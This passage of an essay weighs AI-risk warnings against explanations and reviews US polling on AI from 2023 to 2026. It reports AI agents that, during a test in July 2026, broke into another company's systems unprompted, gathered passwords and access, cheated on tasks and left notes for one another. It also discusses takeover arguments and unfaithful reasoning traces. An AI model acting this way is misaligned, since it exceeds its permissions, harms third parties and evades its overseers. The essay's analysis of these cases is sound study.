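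The argument that proof would come too late is a good answer to a demand for proof, but people who warn of a danger still need to give evidence. Astronomers warn of an asteroid before it hits the Earth, but they also publish its orbit for other astronomers to check, and they withdraw the warning if new observations show that it will miss. The argument applies equally well to any catastrophe that someone can imagine, so we can't use it to decide which ones deserve attention.

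The closest available check on the takeover argument is evidence about its separate steps. The July incident is strong evidence for the second step, because the agents pursued a result that their makers did not want. It also gives some support to the third, because OpenAI describes agents that put their own tasks aside to collect passwords and access that might be useful to the whole group. It is weak evidence for the fourth, because activity on the message board dropped when many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, and by 25 July OpenAI had shut down the model behind most of the attack.

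In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra gave her personal view that the incident was a major warning shot and might be the last one people get. Her own investigation reasonably supports calling it a major warning shot, but it did not test her forecast that it might be the last. Coxon similarly skipped from the early steps to the end when he described the hack to CNN as his scenario for extinction.

The explained warning about the football swindle, near the start of this discussion, is fairly accurate. Its claims that training can produce results developers did not want, and that companies let AI systems operate computers for hours, are well supported. Its claim that a far more capable system would have reason to hide its aim and resist being switched off is still an argument about the future, and a careful speaker would label it as one. The plain warning is less accurate because it describes AI as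 "deceiving people" when the search engine had only repeated a swindler's lie.

### An accurate explanation for late 2026

A short explanation of AI now has to include the fact that developers cannot fully account for what their models do. OpenAI links the July attack to habits that its training had rewarded, such as cheating on tasks and leaving notes for other agents. It found that both became more common or more serious during training. But after weeks of work, the company writes only that this "may have contributed" to what the agents did.

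OpenAI and METR relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning to work out why the agents attacked Hugging Face, but a model's written reasoning can't be taken at face value. Quanta Magazine's article describes a study of several open models in which 30% to 60% of the written steps had almost no effect on the answer. In other experiments, models did just as well when researchers replaced the reasoning with irrelevant text or rows of dots. In the Hugging Face case, the agents' messages and actions largely matched their written reasoning, which makes the account more credible.

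With that included, an explanation for a general reader might run like this:

> Engineers train a language model to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, then train it further by rewarding answers and actions that score well. Companies connect it to search engines and computers so it can do things as well as write. It can solve some problems that have defeated experts, but it still makes mistakes that sound as confident as its correct answers. Sometimes it finds a way to score well that its makers did not want. In July 2026, during a test, hundreds of AI agents broke into another company's computers without anyone telling them to. The people who build these systems are responsible for them, but they cannot fully explain what the systems do and do not always notice it in time. Experts disagree about whether far more capable systems could escape human control for good.

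This passage is under 150 words and contains both an explanation and something close to a warning. A speaker who wanted to calm people might cut the sentences about July and control. One who wanted to alarm them might cut the last sentence or replace "disagree" with "fear". After either cut, the remaining statements would all be true, but the audience would still get a false idea of what is known.

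## The public response since 2023

Pollsters have asked Americans about AI many times since 2023, but they have often changed the wording of their questions, which can shift answers as much as events do. The few questions they have repeated word for word are the best guide to how opinion has changed.

### Three repeated questions

The Pew Research Center asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Its *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) lists the answers since December 2022, when the question took its present form. Gallup (2026), working with Bentley University, asks whether AI does more harm than good. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asks a similar question about people's own daily lives, and Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) compares Quinnipiac's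 results for two years.

| Answer (% of American adults) | Dec 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited (Pew) | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | – | 40 | – | 31 | 39 |
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life (Quinnipiac) | – | – | – | 44 | 55 |

Pew's measure of concern rose 14 points in eight months and then held steady for three years. Gallup's figure fell nine points between 2023 and 2025, while the warnings continued, and then regained most of that drop. Quinnipiac's rose 11 points in one year, although the share of people who said AI affected their daily lives "a lot" was 21% both times.

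People who warn of extinction could more plausibly claim credit for the jump in 2023 than for any other change. Pew surveyed people in December 2022, about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and again from 31 July 2023, two months after the one-sentence statement on extinction. But between the two surveys, millions of people also tried a chatbot for the first time and read about cheating in schools and threats to jobs.

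The flat trend afterwards is weaker evidence against the warnings than it looks, because Pew's question doesn't measure how strongly people feel. Someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is terrified today would give the same answer both times.

Age groups also moved in opposite directions, which the average doesn't show. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that the share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, while the share among people aged 50 to 64 fell from 59% to 47%. Worry about jobs may be part of the reason young adults became more concerned. The share of under-30s who expected AI to leave fewer jobs in the country rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026, though adults aged 30 to 64 also became more pessimistic about jobs.

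Two other surveys published in 2026 do not show trends. NBC News (2026) polled 1,000 registered voters in late February and early March, and they chose "the risks outweigh the benefits of AI" over "the benefits outweigh the risks of AI" by 57% to 34%. The pollsters give no earlier result for comparison, and voters did not have to say which risks they had in mind. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports a University of Wisconsin survey of 2,519 people, published in June 2026 but conducted in October 2025. In it, 49% thought AI would be very or mostly risky for society, but only 24% thought so about themselves. The gap fits the argument from health research that a warning has to persuade people of their own risk.

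### Regulation, and how much people care

Americans already favoured regulating AI, so support had limited room to grow. The most careful measurement of recent change is the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed about 1,300 adults in February and March 2026 and again in June and July, with 1,241 people taking part both times. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65% to 68%, and the share who expected AI to be bad for the country went from 42% to 39%. Either change could be due to chance.

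Opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61% in four months, an increase of 12 points (95% confidence interval about 7 to 17). People's general opinion of AI hardly moved over the same period, so changing views of the technology are unlikely to explain the increase. A data centre is a building that people may see, hear and pay for through their electricity bills, and a local council can refuse it.

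People can also support a policy without caring much about it. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll from May in which 40% of registered voters called federal action on AI regulation extremely urgent and another 37% called it very urgent. But a voter can call something urgent and still rank it below the price of food. Trippenbach and colleagues drew on a June 2025 survey of five countries in which the public ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

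By October 2026 AI had become an election issue in parts of the United States. *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*, a Czech report on iDNES.cz based on the Washington Post's coverage, names the contests for governor of Ohio and for Senate seats in Ohio and Michigan. Some Republican candidates there were distancing themselves from President Trump's support for data centres. AI probably matters more to voters than it did, but much of the increase seems to come from local disputes over data centres. Neither party had much of an advantage on the issue in the spring. When NBC News asked voters which party would handle AI better, 20% chose the Republicans, 19% chose the Democrats, and 33% said neither was any good.

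### What people searched for

Trippenbach and colleagues base their claim that extinction warnings stirred little interest partly on Google Trends, a tool that shows how the popularity of a search term changes over time. They compared worldwide searches for three phrases between August 2021 and September 2025:

- Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the one-sentence statement appeared, but remained very low. They barely reacted to the summit on AI safety that the British government held at Bletchley Park that November.
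- Searches for "AI suicide" rose with news of three deaths: a Belgian man in April 2023, Sewell Setzer in October 2024 and Adam Raine in August 2025. The last peak was by far the most striking.
- Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until the news about Raine, and then rose with it.

The researchers connect a second, smaller peak for "AI extinction" in August 2025 with the surge of interest in Raine's death, so it may not show that the warnings succeeded.

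Google Trends shows relative numbers, scaled so that the highest point on the chart is 100. One very large peak therefore pushes everything else towards the bottom, and a line near zero does not mean that nobody was searching. The results also depend on the phrase chosen. A person alarmed by Geoffrey Hinton on television might search for his name or "will AI kill us", and neither search would count. Trippenbach and colleagues call the data "illustrative but limited" and add that searches do not necessarily predict lasting mobilisation.

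The rise in searches for regulation is the most useful part of this evidence because it suggests that Raine's death led some people to ask what the law should do. But this is only one episode, and some readers may have been looking up a bill that journalists mentioned in their stories about him.

### After the summer of 2026

These search data end almost a year before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so they cannot show whether that attack, or Jacob Coxon's post in September, made people more curious about extinction. The best repeated polls also end too early. Pew finished its interviews on 28 June and Annenberg on 19 July, the day before OpenAI's staff linked their agents to the attack.

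Polls from the autumn suggest that the public was paying attention. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) summarises in its title an Economist/YouGov poll of Americans taken on 18 to 21 September. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. In early October, Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) put the share at 64%.

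How many Americans fear extinction depends heavily on what pollsters ask. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from 30 September, reports that 73% of respondents were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. A few weeks later, ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked how high various risks were, and only 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Both results can be accurate, because people can be concerned about an outcome they think is unlikely.

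| Consequence of the growth of AI | See a high risk |
|---|---|
| AI hacks secure computer systems | 73% |
| Many jobs disappear | 65% |
| People lose the ability to make decisions without AI | 62% |
| Economic inequality increases | 54% |
| Human extinction | 33% |

The order fits Trippenbach and colleagues' message test, in which extinction also came last. Even so, a third of American adults is tens of millions of people. Hacking may have come first because of the Hugging Face attack, but the pollsters would need responses from before July to show this.

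Republicans and Democrats may also be starting to divide over AI's risks. In the Wisconsin survey of October 2025, 47% of Republicans and 49% of Democrats thought AI very or mostly risky for society. In the September 2026 YouGov poll, 29% of Republicans and 53% of Democrats called its risks very serious. The two questions differ, which could account for some of the change. But Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", and in the ABC poll Democrats were again more likely than Republicans to see a high risk of extinction (40% against 24%). The parties are closer on regulation, since most people in both think the federal government regulates AI too little. If fear of AI does become partisan, Dan Kahan's findings about climate change will apply to it better than they have so far.

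### Warnings as advertising

Critics also say that warnings do harm regardless of their effect on the polls, for example by advertising the product. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would limit access to Mythos, a cybersecurity tool, because criminals might misuse it. Sam Altman of OpenAI called this "fear-based marketing". Fast Company points out that OpenAI released its own security tool not long afterwards and also restricted access to it.

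Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, makes the argument more carefully. He accepts that the danger may be real and the people who describe it sincere, but argues that their warnings can help sell AI even if they don't mean them to. OpenAI and Anthropic are both preparing to sell shares to the public, and to raise that much money they need investors to believe that their technology is extraordinarily powerful. A machine that could end civilisation also sounds capable of routine office work.

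Hoes and Gilardi's experiments support the first half of this argument, since people who read headlines about extinction came to think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. Tully and colleagues' finding that people who see AI as magical are keener to use it points the same way, though it is only a correlation. None of these studies showed that a warning about extinction made anyone buy a subscription or a share. Serazio's study of more than seventy television commercials for AI also gives the argument little support, because the themes he found include efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment, and a company can advertise both without mentioning extinction.

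Some evidence suggests the opposite. In Brodeur and colleagues' experiment, a warning about electricity made people expect to use chatbots less. Fast Company argues that warnings damage the companies' brands, and notes that Steve Jobs did not launch the iPhone by talking about the harm it might do to attention spans. This is also conjecture, but the companies' reputation is poor. According to Semafor, only 27% of Americans in the Gallup survey trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. A warning that puts customers off could still lead investors to expect profits.

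Coxon anticipated the charge and wrote in his post, "This is not a marketing stunt." People outside the companies have a stronger reply. Yoshua Bengio is an academic, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want governments to stop the companies from building their most ambitious product, so their warnings are unlikely to be an attempt to sell it. The objection gives listeners a good reason to ask for evidence when the head of an AI company describes how powerful his next model will be, but it has no bearing on whether he is right.

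### Violence

In April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco and then tried to break into OpenAI's headquarters. In *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, Abrams (2026) connects the attack with the way people talk about AI. The suspect had earlier told podcast reporters that he thought AI would probably end the human race, and his manifesto listed AI executives to kill. Abrams also cites the Zizians, a cult-like group linked to six deaths, whose leader came to see AI as a threat to humanity and embraced violence to stop it.

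These cases are evidence that a few violent people believed in an AI catastrophe, but they do not show that warnings made those people violent. Someone already looking for a cause may pick the most dramatic one available, and without AI he might have picked another. Theodore Kaczynski, whom Abrams mentions as an inspiration to later extremists, bombed people for nearly twenty years in the name of stopping technology, long before ChatGPT was released.

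Abrams fills the gap by comparison with the Islamic State and some white supremacists, who have also told followers that the present order is about to end. A person who believes this may feel that ordinary moral rules no longer apply. This mechanism is plausible, but those movements call for violence and give their followers someone to hate, and a statement asking governments to reduce a risk does neither.

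Experiments are unlikely to settle whether warnings lead readers to violence, because the effect would be too rare. Suppose a warning moved one reader in ten million to attack someone. If 110 million people read it, there would be 11 attackers, but a researcher who showed it to 10,000 participants would have to repeat the study about a thousand times before expecting to find one. The lack of experimental evidence therefore doesn't count for or against the warnings.

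People who believe the danger is real can reply that silence would leave everyone exposed to it, and that an attack on one executive would not stop his competitors. Abrams calls it "absolutely necessary" for AI leaders to be open about the risks, but wants them to rely on facts instead of fear. Explaining the risks in detail may do little to prevent violence, though. The Zizians' leader came out of the Rationalist community, an online group that discusses the dangers of AI at length, so a warning with an explanation could appeal to the same sort of person as one without. Speakers can at least say that violence is wrong and would not work, and give frightened listeners something lawful to do. Kim Witte's model supports the same advice for a different reason.

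### Fatalism

Warnings might also persuade people that nothing they do will make a difference. Witte's model predicts this when no remedy looks likely to work, and it may be one reason the gloomy climate message seemed to reduce tree planting.

There is little sign so far that fear of AI makes people give up on policy. In Bullock and colleagues' survey, people who saw more risk were more likely to support a slowdown. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies and 73% were concerned about human survival, so at least 59% must have given both answers. Opposition to data centres also grew during a year of alarming news.

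But telling a pollster that you support a safety standard takes no effort, and a person can do so while thinking the standard useless. Some of the liberals in Engagious' August groups had such doubts, and Battiston and colleagues' warning about jobs raised support for intervention without clearly making people more willing to sign a petition. To measure fatalism, researchers would have to ask people, before and after a warning, whether they think anyone can still reduce the danger. Those who warn can fairly answer that they do propose remedies. The objection then applies mainly to speakers who put the chance of disaster so high that no remedy sounds worth trying.

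### Explaining AI to a whole country

The best-known attempt to explain AI to a whole population is Elements of AI, a free online course that the University of Helsinki and the technology company Reaktor launched in 2018. They first aimed to teach the basics to 1% of Finns and later opened the course to other countries. Advocates of explanation can readily point to its reach, but enrolment figures don't measure whether the course made students calmer, more worried or better at judging an AI system's answers. People who sign up are also likely to be more interested in AI than other Finns, so comparing the two groups could mislead. A government could learn much more by offering such a course in some regions a year before others and surveying both.

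Most Americans have learned that AI can be wrong, even without a national course on it. In the Wisconsin survey, 74% agreed that an AI's answer might be wrong even when it sounds definite, and 68% rejected the claim that AI never makes things up if it has an internet connection. Much of this knowledge may come from experience, since 53% had seen AI give a wrong answer that sounded real. Many people still misunderstand AI in other ways. Only 51% rejected the idea that a well-written prompt always gets the truth, and 42% agreed that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do".

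Almost half of the same respondents considered AI very or mostly risky for society, so knowledge of its mistakes and concern about it can evidently both be widespread. Eom and colleagues do not report whether the people who knew most about such mistakes were more or less worried than the rest.

### Why the trends cannot settle the dispute

Too much has changed since 2023 to attribute the public response to warnings or explanations alone. People have read warnings about extinction, explanations of chatbots' mistakes, and advertisements for chatbots. Companies have built data centres near people's homes. People have also worried more about their jobs, and a growing number use AI themselves. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that about a quarter of adults used chatbots daily by February 2026, and that the share who say they use ChatGPT has more than doubled since 2023,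 though Pew changed the wording of that question.

Some of these changes may cancel out. In Annenberg's summer survey, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to be bad for the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. If growing use had lowered concern by five points since 2023 and warnings had raised it by five, Pew would have recorded no change. The result would have been the same if neither had any effect, so a campaigner could not tell from the polls alone which had happened.

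More frequent polling would help only a little. Daily polls would let researchers compare answers from just before and after Coxon's post, but many respondents would also have been reading about the Hugging Face attack. A campaign could run a better test by broadcasting its message in a randomly chosen half of a country's television regions, then surveying people in every region several months later. If a third group of regions saw an explanation instead, researchers could compare the two strategies in conditions close to those in which the public normally encounters them.
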